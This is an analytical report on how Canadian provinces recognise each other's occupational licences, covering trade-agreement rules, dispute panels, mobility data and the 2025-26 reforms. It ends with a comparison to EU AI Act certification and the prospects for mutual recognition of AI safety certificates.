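Recognition seems to have encouraged regulators to bring their standards together. According to the Labour Mobility Coordinating Group, by 2014 the professional regulators of dentists, accountants, pharmacists, nurses and doctors were all working on shared exams or common descriptions of what a newcomer must be able to do. The group credited the 2009 rule, and its officials had an interest in doing so because they looked after that rule. Its explanation is still plausible, because a regulator that has to accept another province's nurses has a strong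 reason to care how that province tests them. The group also acknowledged that only a few occupations had fully reconciled their approaches, although workers could generally move anyway.

Until recently, the public had little systematic information about how regulators handled individual applications. Grady and Macmillan had recommended in 2007 that officials repeat their survey every year. Article 708(5) now requires each province to collect figures from its regulators and publish them annually. For every occupation, the province must report the number of complete applications from workers licensed elsewhere in Canada, the average processing time and the outcomes. It must also report how many people applied for their first licence, excluding those who trained abroad. The duty does not bind the three territories until two years after the amendment took effect.

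Those first-licence figures could help test the fear about doctors. If one province's easy rules were drawing in people who meant to work elsewhere, its first-time applications should rise, and its new licensees should then apply to other provinces. But the published figures won't show this directly, because Article 708(5) doesn't require a host province to say which province each applicant came from.

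The article doesn't require regulators to give their reasons for refusing people either. If Saskatchewan reports in 2028 that it turned away 8% of nurses from other provinces, readers won't know whether those nurses had disciplinary records or the regulator was slow to accept the rule. The count also includes only complete applications, so it will leave out a nurse who gave up while waiting for a letter from Manitoba.

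## When may a province refuse, and who decides?

A host province's regulator may turn down a licensed worker because of something in her record, such as a suspension. The host's government, but not its regulator, may also impose an extra requirement on everyone licensed in her home province, on the grounds that they lack a skill the job needs. A country accepting foreign AI certificates would face the same choice between rejecting one model that had caused trouble and rejecting every certificate from a country whose tests left something out.

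### Refusing one person

Article 705(4) of the Canadian Free Trade Agreement describes four situations in which a regulator may look past an applicant's licence.

One ground for refusal is misconduct. The regulator can refuse a worker, or restrict what she does, if it considers this necessary to protect the public because of complaints or disciplinary or criminal proceedings. These must concern her competence, conduct or character, but they can have taken place anywhere. A nurse whom Nova Scotia disciplined years ago may therefore be refused or restricted in Saskatchewan, even if Manitoba has licensed her since.

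The regulator can also require training or an exam from someone who hasn't practised for a specified period, and the agreement doesn't set the length of that period. But the ban on treating newcomers more harshly still applies, so if Saskatchewan lets its own nurses return after four years away without a refresher course, it can't demand one from a Manitoba nurse who has been away for three.

Language is a third ground for refusal, though only for workers who haven't already passed an equivalent test. Québec, Nunavut and the Northwest Territories have more freedom, because the labour mobility chapter doesn't apply to their official language requirements.

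The last situation concerns restricted licences. If Manitoba allows a doctor to practise only under supervision, Saskatchewan can impose an equivalent restriction. If Saskatchewan has no equivalent kind of licence, it can refuse the doctor. This could matter a good deal in medicine, where registration categories are hard to match.

### Exceptions for everyone from a province

"Exception" is the official term for an extra requirement on a whole group of workers. Regulators can't approve exceptions, according to the governments' joint website, workersmobility.ca. This is probably a useful check, since some members of a professional college may want less competition, while a minister also has to deal with the other provinces.

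The government must pursue a "legitimate objective", restrict mobility no more than necessary to achieve it, and not use the objective as a pretext for keeping workers out. workersmobility.ca's *Additional Requirements to Achieve a Legitimate Objective for Labour Mobility* lists eight objectives, including public safety, health, consumer protection, the environment, and adequate social and health services in every region. Grady and Macmillan note that the AIT's original list also included "labour market development" and let provinces limit the number of workers in an occupation to contain health spending. Neither is on the current list, so a province would now struggle to defend a barrier on the grounds that it helps the local job market.

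Most of the argument is about necessity, where the province must prove an actual material deficiency. In the example in Article 707(2), the occupation must cover materially different work in the two provinces, and that difference must leave the worker without a critical skill for the job in the host province.

Suppose dental hygienists in province A give local anaesthetic injections and hygienists in province B don't. A could probably require newcomers from B to take a course on injections. It couldn't make them sit its whole hygiene exam, because that would restrict them more than necessary. It also couldn't require the course for hygienists from province C, who already give injections. Even for B's hygienists, a compulsory course might go too far if A could license them for everything except injections.

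The government then sends the Forum of Labour Market Ministers a notice that justifies the measure and gives its expected duration. The current form, workersmobility.ca's *Notice of Measure to Achieve a Legitimate Objective for Labour Mobility* (2025), has columns for the provinces affected, the material differences, the extra requirements and any conditions on the licence. The Forum publishes the measures online. Some provinces let people work under a limited licence while they complete the requirements, according to workersmobility.ca's *Additional Requirements by Occupation*.

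A province can make an exception without the agreement of other governments. Those governments can object, and can even challenge a measure before it takes effect, but otherwise the exception stands. Delay then no longer helps the worker, who has to meet the extra requirement until someone gets it removed.

In 2014 the Labour Mobility Coordinating Group counted 43 exceptions in 14 of the nearly 400 occupations that the rule covered. The group said that most exceptions reflected significant differences in the work itself. Governments still say that "very few" occupations have exceptions.

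A count of the occupations with exceptions doesn't show how many people are affected. An exception for teachers would affect far more people than one for hunting guides. The count also doesn't show whether the exceptions were justified, because the government that wants an exception also approves it.

### Ontario's case against the accountants

Ontario posted an exception on 6 November 2009, three months after the general duty to accept licences took effect. It covered certified general accountants (CGAs), who held one of Canada's three main accounting qualifications at the time. Ontario would assess CGAs licensed elsewhere against its own requirements before they could practise public accounting, which includes auditing companies.

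Manitoba began a formal dispute in November 2010, and British Columbia, Alberta and Saskatchewan joined on its side. British Columbia had an interest because about 1,200 of the 2,200 CGAs who practised public accounting in Canada worked there, according to the Government of B.C.'s *Dispute resolution expands opportunities for B.C. CGAs*. Talks failed, and the panel's report of January 2012 led to a three-month deadline for Ontario to change its rules.

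Ontario's defence had two parts, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Labour mobility in dispute* describes the one about training. Ontario's public accounting council had adopted courses and exams based on international standards. Ontario said that the national CGA programme fell short of them, so CGAs from elsewhere risked having a material deficiency.

The other part was Ontario's claim to the panel that it had more "high risk consumers" than Manitoba because it had over 80% of Canada's capital markets. The panel found no meaningful difference between Ontario's market and the rest of Canada's, and no difference in what public accountants do. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Labor Mobility for Canadian Accountants* quotes the panel's answer at length.

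The size of a market isn't evidence that an accountant from Winnipeg lacks a skill, though Ontario was right that a bad audit of a large listed company can hurt many investors. Ontario also applied the exception to every CGA from another province, including those who would only audit small businesses.

The panel noted that Ontario had compared courses and exams but said little about work experience, which also counts towards a licence. It didn't accept that the differences in education left CGAs with an actual deficiency, and it called the alleged risk to consumers "mere conjecture". Ontario might have done better with figures, for example on how CGAs from other provinces had performed in its exams or how often clients had complained about them.

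The panel held that denying someone an opportunity is itself an injury, so Manitoba didn't have to prove how much money its accountants had lost.

This standard of proof is hard to meet for a regulator worried about a new risk. An AI regulator might fear that foreign-certified models could help someone build a weapon, even though no model had yet done so. If a panel expected evidence of harm, the regulator would lose. It would have a better chance if it could run its own tests and show that certified models failed them.

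The panel recommended that Ontario withdraw the exception and comply by 15 April 2012. Ontario didn't appeal and said it expected to comply, though it was disappointed that the panel hadn't given its evidence more weight. It also pointed out that the panel had accepted its good faith and urged the provinces' regulators to harmonise their standards. By the deadline, the exception was almost two and a half years old.

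### A crane operator and a social worker

A Québec crane operator, called Mr. X in the official documents, had a simpler complaint against Ontario. His Québec certificate covered tower cranes. Ontario had three crane licences, one for tower cranes and two for mobile cranes of different lifting capacities, and it required a practical test for the tower crane licence from anyone who hadn't trained in Ontario.

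*Rapport relatif à la demande présentée par Monsieur X du Québec* (Bernier, 2011) describes what happened next. Mr. X first contacted Ontario in January 2009. That May he got a provisional certificate for mobile cranes, but he said construction employers wouldn't accept it. He got a mobile crane licence in June 2010. Québec officials raised the tower crane with Ontario and told him he would have to take the test. He filed a formal complaint in December 2010. Bernier, Québec's appointed screener, allowed it to proceed after checking only that it wasn't frivolous or meant to harass Ontario, and that the claim of harm had a reasonable basis.

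The panel ruled in 2012. A witness later told a House of Commons committee that the panel had matched Mr. X's certificate to an Ontario category and instructed Ontario to license him and pay him $1,500, according to openparliament.ca. The witness said Ontario's defence was about training hours and a missing licence category, while Bernier described a dispute over the practical test. It took Mr. X about three years to get a licence for work he was already qualified to do in Québec.

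British Columbia successfully defended a refusal that same year, in a case about one man's character. Alberta brought the case under the two provinces' Trade, Investment and Labour Mobility Agreement, and the panel gave its reasons in the *Report of the Article 27 Panel* (2012).

Alberta licensed a social worker provisionally in 2006, knowing he had a troubled past. He had to attend counselling, work under supervision for three years, tell employers about his ethical violations and take a university course on professional boundaries. He met the conditions, and Alberta gave him a full licence in December 2009. British Columbia had turned him down in 2008 and refused him again in January 2011. It cited three criminal offences, three bankruptcies, at least four lost jobs or job offers, and a series of refusals by other regulators.

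Alberta argued that its licence settled the matter, so British Columbia couldn't investigate him again. It also pointed out that British Columbia let some employers hire unregistered social workers, so registration could hardly be essential to public safety. British Columbia answered that those employers were highly sophisticated, and that the duty to recognise a licence covered education, training and experience but not character.

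Two of the three panellists agreed with British Columbia that a host could refuse someone over character. They worried that regulators could use this as a loophole, so they limited it to exceptional circumstances. The host would also have to produce evidence of bad character, whereas a first-time applicant normally has to show good character. British Columbia's regulator had more than 1,100 pages on the man. It had also approved 43 of the 47 social workers who had applied from Alberta since 2010, and the other four had withdrawn or were still waiting. The panel accepted the refusal but criticised the 20 months it had taken.

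James Horsman, who had chaired the accountants panel, also chaired this one and dissented. He wrote that Alberta had considered the man's past and that nobody there had complained about him since 2006. He thought British Columbia was attacking Alberta's process without proving anything was wrong with it. He also asked who would judge the evidence of bad character, and whether trade panels would have to do it every time.

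Horsman's last point is good, because three trade experts aren't an obvious choice to assess a social worker. But the majority's position seems more workable, because a home regulator can miss something or decide to take a chance, and the host's residents bear the consequences. The panel recognised this when it said that provinces may tolerate somewhat different levels of risk, although it rejected British Columbia's "zero tolerance" as unrealistic.

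Under the current national agreement, a regulator can refuse an applicant based on complaints and on disciplinary or criminal proceedings from anywhere. The social worker's criminal record and his history with other regulators would probably still count against him, but his bankruptcies alone probably wouldn't.

British Columbia had also asked the panel to make Alberta hand over the documents behind its decision to license him, but the panel refused. A host that doubts a home regulator's judgement may therefore have to argue its case without seeing how that regulator reached its decision.

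### What happens when a province loses

Ontario had good reason to take the 2012 accountants ruling more seriously than an earlier one. The earlier case began in December 1999, when Manitoba's association of certified general accountants complained about Ontario's licensing law for public accountants. A panel ruled against Ontario in October 2001. Ontario passed a new law in 2004, which took effect in November 2005, almost six years after the complaint.

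New Brunswick's association won a similar ruling against Québec in August 2005. Grady and Macmillan reported in 2007 that Québec was still discussing what to do about it.

A province that ignored a ruling faced little risk. The winning government could withdraw some of the agreement's benefits from it, but none had ever done so, and Grady and Macmillan didn't find the threat very credible. Of the 22 labour mobility disputes they counted in the agreement's first eleven years, only seven had ended in a settlement, and five had gone inactive.

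British Columbia and Alberta's agreement was tougher, allowing court-enforceable awards of up to $5 million against a government that failed to comply. By the time of the 2012 accountants ruling, governments had added financial penalties to the AIT as well. The penalties may explain why Ontario accepted a three-month deadline, but complying was also easier in 2012, when Ontario only had to withdraw a notice, than in 2001, when it had to change a law.

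Under the Canadian Free Trade Agreement's rules on disputes between governments, which begin at *Article 1003*, a panel reports on whether a province has broken the agreement. The losing province can appeal if it thinks the panel made a legal error, treated it unfairly or exceeded its powers. If it still hasn't complied a year after the report, or by another date the panel has set, the winner can have the panel reconvene. The panel can then order the losing province to pay a penalty, up to a maximum fixed for that province.

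The panel must consider how serious the breach is, how much it affects the market, whether the province has broken the agreement before, and whether it has tried in good faith to comply. A province can't easily refuse to pay. It must either let the winner enforce the penalty like a court order against the government, or lodge a bank guarantee for its maximum penalty. The model guarantee in the Canadian Free Trade Agreement's *Annex 1001.4(c)(ii)* commits the bank to pay on demand, even if the province objects.

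The winning government can also still retaliate by withdrawing benefits of equivalent value, starting with the same sector, as long as it respects the constitution. It might, for instance, stop recognising some of the other province's licences. This would punish workers who had nothing to do with the dispute, so a fine seems much fairer.

### Who can bring a case

A government can bring a case for itself or for a person with a substantial connection to it. In labour mobility disputes, a licence from the province counts as a substantial connection, so Manitoba could take up the case of a nurse it had licensed even after she had moved away.

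A worker can also bring a case herself under the Canadian Free Trade Agreement (*Article 1014* onward). She must first ask her own government to act for her, and it may tell her to go through all the regulator's internal appeals before it decides. If it declines or doesn't answer within 30 days, she has 60 days to start the case. She must also agree in advance to pay costs if a panel orders her to. Under the AIT, a screener like Bernier first decided whether a complaint could proceed, but now the province she is complaining about can ask the panel to dismiss a frivolous one.

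The worker would normally have to allow at least 120 days for talks with the other province. Choosing a panel can take 40 days, written submissions another 60, and the hearing may come up to 30 days after that. With the 30 days for her own government's decision, this adds up to 280 days before the hearing. The other province then normally has a year to comply before it risks a penalty. Any penalty goes into a fund for research, education and other projects that promote internal trade, but the worker can recover some of her costs.

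Most people with a complaint begin with their province's Labour Mobility Coordinator, an official who tries to settle matters informally. Formal cases are rare. Panels under the AIT issued 16 reports, including appeals and follow-up rulings, and only four were about licences, three of which concerned accountants. In July 2026 the Canadian Free Trade Agreement's official page on disputes listed no cases between governments and one brought by a private party, a contracting company's complaint against New Brunswick.

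Coordinators may be solving most problems, and the 2012 rulings may have discouraged governments from posting weak exceptions. The guidance for governments on workersmobility.ca is that exceptions should be unusual and need strong evidence. But the lack of cases could also mean that a formal complaint isn't worth the trouble for most workers. A worker who could prepare for an extra exam in two months has little reason to wait nine months for a hearing.

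## How well has the system worked, and what did governments change in 2025 and 2026?

Panels have ruled on so few licensing cases that their reports show little about how ordinary applicants fare. The 2004/05 survey found that regulators turned away 35% of applicants from other provinces, but no one seems to have repeated it nationally. Alberta has kept its own count, and its figures are encouraging but limited.

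### What Alberta counted

Every year Alberta's advanced education ministry asks the province's professional regulators how many people applied for a licence and how long they waited. All 71 regulators replied for 2021 and reported 47,213 applications from within Canada, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta Labour Mobility Survey Report 2021* (2023). Of these, 12,046 (26%) came from people who already held a licence in another province or territory.

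That share was 19% in 2012 and stayed between 17% and 24% until 2019. It rose to 30% in 2020, partly because first-time applications fell by more than a quarter that year, the first of the pandemic. The ministry warns that regulators reported inconsistently over the years, so small changes probably mean little. Its comparison starts three years after the 2009 rule took effect, so it can't be used to compare the periods before and after the rule.

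More than half of the 2021 applicants from elsewhere wanted to sell insurance. General, life, and accident and sickness agents made up 6,854 of the 12,046, compared with 895 licensed practical nurses, 763 engineers and 357 teachers. Many of the agents presumably stayed where they were and sold policies to Albertans by phone or online. An AI developer could similarly sell in dozens of countries without moving to any of them.

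Regulators took six business days on average to process a transfer, compared with eight for a first licence in Alberta. Doctors and midwives were among those who waited two days or less. But the slowest transfer took 114 days, and the ministry dropped extreme values before it calculated the averages. Processing time is also counted only from when an application is complete. Regulators ranked missing documents as the top cause of delay and confirmation from the home regulator as the second, so the averages probably leave out much of that waiting.

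APEGA, which regulates Alberta's engineers and geoscientists, decided 1,048 applications from other provinces in 2024, in an average of less than four business days. Alberta law gives it 20 business days to decide and 10 more to inform the applicant, according to APEGA's annual report for the following year. Engineers are a favourable case, though, because their regulators already accepted each other's licences with little difficulty before they were required to.

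The survey leaves out the skilled trades, because the ministry has no data on tradespeople from other provinces. Our electrician wouldn't appear in it.

### Ontario's figures and the employers' complaints

In 2022, 9.6% of applicants to Ontario's regulated professions had trained in another province, but only 6.4% of the province's licensed professionals had, according to *A New Trade War, an Old Barrier*, a C.D. Howe Institute memo (Zhang, 2025). Zhang takes the gap as a sign of barriers to recognition.

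The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The first figure covers one year's applicants, while the second covers everyone who holds a licence, including people licensed decades ago. If moving to Ontario has become more common, the first figure will be higher even if Ontario accepts everybody. The figures also record where people trained, but the trade agreement protects only people who hold a licence.

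Refusal rates would show how well the system has worked, but Zhang notes that Canada has no national data on them. The number of occupations with formal exceptions has barely changed, with Zhang counting 13 in July 2025, compared with 14 in 2014.

Employers complain mostly about waiting. Statistics Canada's *Labour mobility within regulated occupations in Canada* (2024) reports that 28.0% of businesses surveyed in the last quarter of 2023 had hired someone in a regulated occupation during the previous year. Of those, 17.0% had hired a person with a licence from another province or territory, so fewer than one in twenty Canadian businesses had made such a hire. Rates varied widely by size, from 7.5% for employers with one to four staff to 48.7% for those with 100 or more.

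Among businesses that had hired or considered hiring from another province, 35.5% named the wait for a licence as an obstacle (56.9% in health care), 29.7% named cost, and 22.6% named the effort of verifying a licence. Only 18.0% were worried about the person's knowledge or skills, and 33.8% reported no obstacle. Employers have a lot to lose from an incompetent hire, so it is reassuring that about twice as many named delay as ability.

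Other surveys are less encouraging. *Stuck at the border* (2025), from the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, reports that nearly half of the small businesses that answered its April 2025 survey had trouble hiring or using workers across provincial lines, but only 207 businesses answered. Another widely used figure is that about a quarter of employers failed to hire out-of-province candidates because of licensing. Zhang dates it to spring 2025, while Sondhi (2026), in *Labour Mobility Progress Is Real, But Canada's Work Is Not Done*, dates what looks like the same figure to 2023.

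Alberta's six-day figure is compatible with the employers' complaints. Sondhi, an economist at TD Bank, notes that a nurse practitioner can wait up to three months in some provinces once documents, fees and background checks are included. Sondhi concludes that the remaining problem is more administrative than legal, which fits the survey answers.

### Did recognition make more people move?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the 2009 rule. That would be hard to do because the rule applied to every province at once, leaving none for comparison, and a recession was changing where people looked for work.

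The closest evidence is about doctors. In 2010 Saskatchewan joined British Columbia and Alberta in the New West Partnership, the regional agreement that replaced TILMA. Anand's *Doctors Within Borders* uses counts of doctors in 29 specialties across all the provinces from 2000 to 2020. It applies difference-in-differences, comparing the change between provinces that the agreement newly linked with the change elsewhere.

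After Saskatchewan joined, the number of doctors moving between the newly linked provinces was 7.7% above its earlier trend, and the number staying in their own province was 9.1% below its earlier trend. There was no statistically significant change in pay. Anand estimates that the old barriers cost the equivalent of $13,573 a year in wages per doctor.

This result is slightly puzzling because the national rule already gave doctors much the same right from August 2009. The western provinces may have applied their own agreement more seriously, or something else, such as a strong resource economy, may have drawn doctors west in those years. Anand gives a good reason to doubt the second explanation. The effect appeared only in specialties where transferring a credential had been difficult, whereas a boom should have attracted doctors of all kinds.

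Other Canadian findings are weaker. Zhang's memo cites a 2020 study that found regional agreements had largely failed to increase moves between provinces. Zhang's earlier doctoral thesis, *The regulation of occupations and labour market outcomes in Canada*, used survey data on people aged 21 to 34 from 1993 to 2010. It found no correlation between having a licensed job and moving to another province, although union members did move less. If licences hardly held young workers back before 2009, accepting those licences couldn't have helped them much. But the lack of correlation doesn't rule out an effect, because people who choose licensed professions may be more willing to move in the first place.

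Research on the United States, where each state licenses separately, does find that licensing reduces mobility, by 7% according to Zhang's memo. Johnson and Kleiner studied the question with migration data from the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, according to the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Occupational Licensing Reduces Interstate Mobility* (2026). Even if the 7% applied to Canada, it would be closer to an upper limit on the gain from mutual recognition than a forecast of it, because recognition can at best undo the whole reduction.

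Most people who don't move stay for reasons that regulators can't change. In Statistics Canada's *Barriers to labour mobility in Canada*, which uses a 2016 survey of unemployed people, the main reasons for turning down a job elsewhere were staying near family and friends, caring for relatives, and having a spouse or children who didn't want to go. Only about a third said nothing would stop them from taking a job in another province.

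### Did quality fall?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the complaint and disciplinary records of workers who transferred with those of workers first licensed in the host province. Regulators hold both sets of records, but the new reporting duty in the Canadian Free Trade Agreement won't require them to publish either set.

The evidence that quality held up is indirect. Few employers doubted the skills of people from other provinces. The Archbridge Institute, a think tank that compares the provinces' licensing rules, notes that recent research has found little evidence that licensing improves quality. If that is right, a host province probably risks little by accepting someone from a province with a somewhat lower standard. But the research is mostly American and does not cover AI models, and an average across many occupations may not apply to surgery.

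In 2009 the medical regulators' most prominent warning was that rural and remote areas might lose doctors. ihtoday.ca's *New Rules may Strip Rural, Remote Areas of their Physicians, Colleges Warn* quotes Dennis Kendel, registrar of Saskatchewan's medical college, who thought the drafters had "failed to assess the potential unintended consequences in the health sector". Prime Minister Stephen Harper defended the rule by arguing that Canadians should be free to work in their fields anywhere in the country.

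If Anand's figures are correct, Kendel was partly right. More doctors moved and fewer stayed, which the rule's supporters wanted but rural hospitals fear. Doctors seem happy with this trade-off. In March 2025 the president of the Canadian Medical Association told The Globe and Mail that doctors wanted "to be able to move around the country".

There is little evidence on whether workers pick the easiest regulator. In 2021, 43 of Alberta's regulators recorded where their 3,788 transferring workers came from. Of these, 1,602 came from Ontario and 1,051 from British Columbia, which is unsurprising because Ontario is very large and British Columbia borders Alberta. Prince Edward Island accounted for 87 and Nova Scotia for 55, although Nova Scotia has about six times as many people. In a few small professions, nearly all of Alberta's applicants had a licence from elsewhere, including 95% of dietitians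 and all denturists, who make and fit dentures.

These oddities could come from regulator-shopping, a shortage of Alberta graduates, or regulators filling in the form differently. A better test would check how long each person had held the first licence and whether they had worked under it. Somebody who gets a licence in one province and applies to another three weeks later is probably shopping. A government that accepted foreign AI certificates could similarly check whether the developer had any real business in the country that issued the certificate.

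### Why governments acted again

*A Call for Coherence* (Manucha, 2025) traces the next reforms to the tariffs that President Trump threatened and imposed from early 2025. It compares the reforms with Confederation, which followed the American cancellation of a trade agreement in 1866. The federal internal trade minister told The Globe and Mail that the threats had "provided impetus". Labour ministers also presented worker mobility as a way to soften the effect of tariffs, according to the Forum of Labour Market Ministers (2026).

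Tombe (2025) argued in *Breaking Barriers* that provinces could recognise each other's rules as substitutes for their own without waiting for a national deal. Smith (2026) reports in *Premiers poised to take next big steps on internal free trade* that the International Monetary Fund estimates that removing every obstacle to internal trade other than geography could raise Canada's GDP by 6.8%, with most of the gain in services. Licensing is only one of those obstacles, so its share of the gain must be much smaller.

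Ontario, Nova Scotia and Prince Edward Island all passed their own recognition laws, and Manucha complains that their approaches varied. Still, Manucha told Smith that governments had done more in two years than at any other time since 1867.

### The federal test for "comparable" rules

The federal Free Trade and Labour Mobility in Canada Act, in force since 1 January 2026, treats goods and services differently from workers.

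A product that meets a provincial rule counts as meeting the federal rule if the two are "comparable". Under Department of Justice Canada's text of the Act, the two main conditions are that the rules deal with the same aspect of the product and have a similar objective. The Government of Canada's *Free Trade and Labour Mobility in Canada Regulations* (2025) define these conditions. Two rules deal with the same aspect if they cover the same feature or process and apply to the same company or the same stage in the product's life. They have a similar objective if they serve the same public interest, such as safety or environmental protection.

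Neither condition concerns how strict the rules are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a federal rule limits a fridge to 400 kilowatt-hours a year and a provincial rule allows 450. The rules cover the same feature and serve the same interest, so a fridge that uses 430 would be accepted in interprovincial trade even though it exceeds the federal limit. The government's guide for businesses describes comparable rules as ones that "achieve the same goal". That seems more demanding than the Act, which requires only that the rules be intended to achieve a similar goal.

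The same test would be lenient for AI certificates. The 95% and 99% refusal rules in the earlier example would count as comparable, though a rule on nerve agents and a rule on hacking probably wouldn't.

The Act has some protections against abuse. The federal regulator responsible for a rule may decide whether a provincial one is comparable. The provincial rule must also come from a province that regulates the producer or distributor, so a company can't just pick the laxest province. A provincial permit doesn't replace a federal permit. The regulations also exclude food safety, dairy and hazardous waste.

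The Act sets no comparability test for workers. A federal regulator must accept a provincial licence if the holder is in good standing, pays the fees and takes any required oath. The Act also protects federal regulators from civil lawsuits over recognition decisions made in good faith, though not from judicial review or trade disputes. That protection is sensible because a regulator that could be sued over someone else's mistake would have a strong reason to look for grounds to refuse.

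In practice the Act affects very few people. The Government of Canada's *User Guide for businesses and workers* lists land surveyors on federal territory and four kinds of railway job. The surveyors no longer sit an exam on federal jurisdiction. The railway workers must still pass all the federal exams, with at least 80% in the classroom part, because provincial certificates don't cover federal rules or the particular route. Nurses, doctors and construction workers are unaffected, because the provinces alone regulate them.

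### Ontario lets people start first

Ontario's reform affects far more workers and directly addresses the delay that employers complain about. Its "as of right" rule has applied to more than fifty occupations outside health care since 1 January 2026, including engineers, architects and electricians, according to The National Law Review's *Easing Restrictions on Trade in Services for Regulated Professions in Canada* (2026). Previously, people could wait up to six months to start work.

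Our electrician could use this permission to start work within ten business days, with six months to finish the full application. She can use it only once, so she can't keep renewing it instead of registering.

Doctors and nurses already had a similar arrangement. In January 2026 Ontario extended it to 16 more groups of health workers, including dentists, pharmacists and midwives, according to Policy Options (2026).

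The worker can earn a living while Ontario's regulator completes the full check. Until it finishes, Ontario's residents rely on the home regulator's judgement for up to six months. This risk seems small for most occupations, because Ontario would have had to accept the licence anyway. Sondhi wants other provinces to copy the model.

### The agreement on goods and services, and Québec's objections

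Governments have also made progress on mutual recognition of products. The Canadian Mutual Recognition Agreement covers the sale of goods, and in January 2026 the first ministers (the prime minister and premiers) asked for it to be extended to other sectors by the end of the year. The preamble to the federal Act states a broader goal, that a good, service or worker that meets one jurisdiction's requirements would be treated as meeting every jurisdiction's.

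On 4 December 2026 the internal trade ministers met in Toronto and "substantially concluded" talks on a version that also covers services, according to the Committee on Internal Trade. They hope to sign it in early 2027. The agreement should spare businesses some of the approvals they now need in each province where they sell.

The ministers also worked on a model law for recognising goods, services and workers. The Brandon Sun's *Committee on Internal Trade making headway on movement of goods* (2026) reported an agreement in principle, but the ministers said only that talks on such an agreement were substantively complete. A model law would give the provinces one text to adopt in place of the various statutes of 2025. The ministers paired it with the target of ten business days for recognising a worker's credentials.

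Québec is staying out of both. It took no position at the August meeting because of its election, according to the Government of Yukon (2026). In December it declared that it won't join an agreement in principle that provides for drafting a model law. The communiqué records no reason, but Québec guards its legislative powers carefully and would naturally dislike a template written with twelve other governments.

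Québec gave three reasons for objecting to the ten-day target. It thinks the 30-day limit strikes a balance, and that a shorter one would be hard to justify without "a clearly demonstrated problem" and difficult to carry out.

The evidence partly supports Québec's position. Alberta's regulators were already averaging six business days in 2021, so a ten-day limit would change little for the typical regulator there. But averages hide the slow cases, and health care employers clearly see a problem. A tighter limit on the host regulator also wouldn't speed up a home regulator that takes weeks to send a letter.

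Registries may help more with that. Most provinces and territories now have an online register of certified tradespeople, and the rest expected to have one by the end of 2026. Ontario could then look up a Nova Scotia certificate in minutes. In July, labour ministers from interested provinces agreed to set up a working group on letting workers start sooner and on a shared digital platform.

If Québec keeps to its position, the time limits will depend on which way a worker moves. A nurse moving from Montréal to Toronto could start work within ten business days, while one moving from Toronto to Montréal might wait 30 days for a decision and would still have to meet Québec's French requirements.

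## Which AI safety certificates exist, and does any country accept another's?

Ontario can license an electrician from Nova Scotia without testing her because Nova Scotia has already decided that she is competent. As of December 2026, few comparable decisions exist for AI systems. The European Union has the most detailed rules for certifying AI, but most of them don't apply until December 2027, and many developers will assess their own systems. Most other governments rely on voluntary schemes or test models without certifying them. Outside the EU's shared market, no government seems to have promised to accept another's AI certificates.

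### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mostly by their use. Uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights count as "high-risk". Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also complete a conformity assessment before they sell the system in the EU, as VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

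For most high-risk uses, the developer does the assessment itself. A company that makes CV-sorting software, for example, will check its own product and procedures, then sign a declaration that they comply. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses. Under Article 43 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

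A foreign regulator could make little use of such a declaration, because only the seller has judged the software, as if our electrician had signed her own certificate.

The rule is stricter for face recognition and other biometric systems, whose developers can assess themselves only if they have followed official technical standards. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an independent assessor approved by an EU member state. Most of the standards don't exist yet, so a developer seeking approval today would need a notified body. AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the product's existing approval procedure, which may or may not involve a notified body.

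The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling that type without certification until it significantly changes the design. A foreign buyer therefore can't treat a system's sale in Europe as evidence that someone has assessed it.

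### One standard and a handful of assessors

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it checks each finished standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows a listed standard, its system is legally presumed to comply, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains.

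The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, had reached the Official Journal. It sets requirements for a developer's quality management in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The only standard with this legal effect therefore covers how a company runs itself and doesn't settle how often a CV-sorting system may wrongly reject a good candidate.

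There isn't much time to finish the other standards. The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A draft standard on logging is due to be published on 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. If the Commission takes as long to list that one, it will do so around 1 September, which would give developers three months to adapt before the rules apply.

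Assessors are also scarce. The testing company DEKRA was the first to be accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced in March that it had obtained a temporary accreditation for the same work. The Dutch national accreditation council accredited both companies.

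BSI describes its accreditation as allowing it to perform these assessments, but there is another step. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, from a German regulator, explains that a national authority must verify an assessor and formally notify the Commission and the other member states. Only then can the assessor certify anything under the Act. (The same page implies that every high-risk system needs a notified body, which overstates the rule.)

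The 2026 amendment is meant to increase the number of bodies that can assess AI. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, so these bodies will need full approval under the AI Act to continue assessing AI.

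The amendment also introduces a list of codes for what each notified body is competent to assess. Some codes refer to the type of product, some to the type of biometric system and some to the underlying technology. The codes should help any government that later wants to recognise EU assessors, because it could accept a body for face recognition without accepting it for surgical robots.

### Frontier models have rules but no certificate

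No EU body issues a certificate for a general chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, like the one in the earlier invented example. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly.

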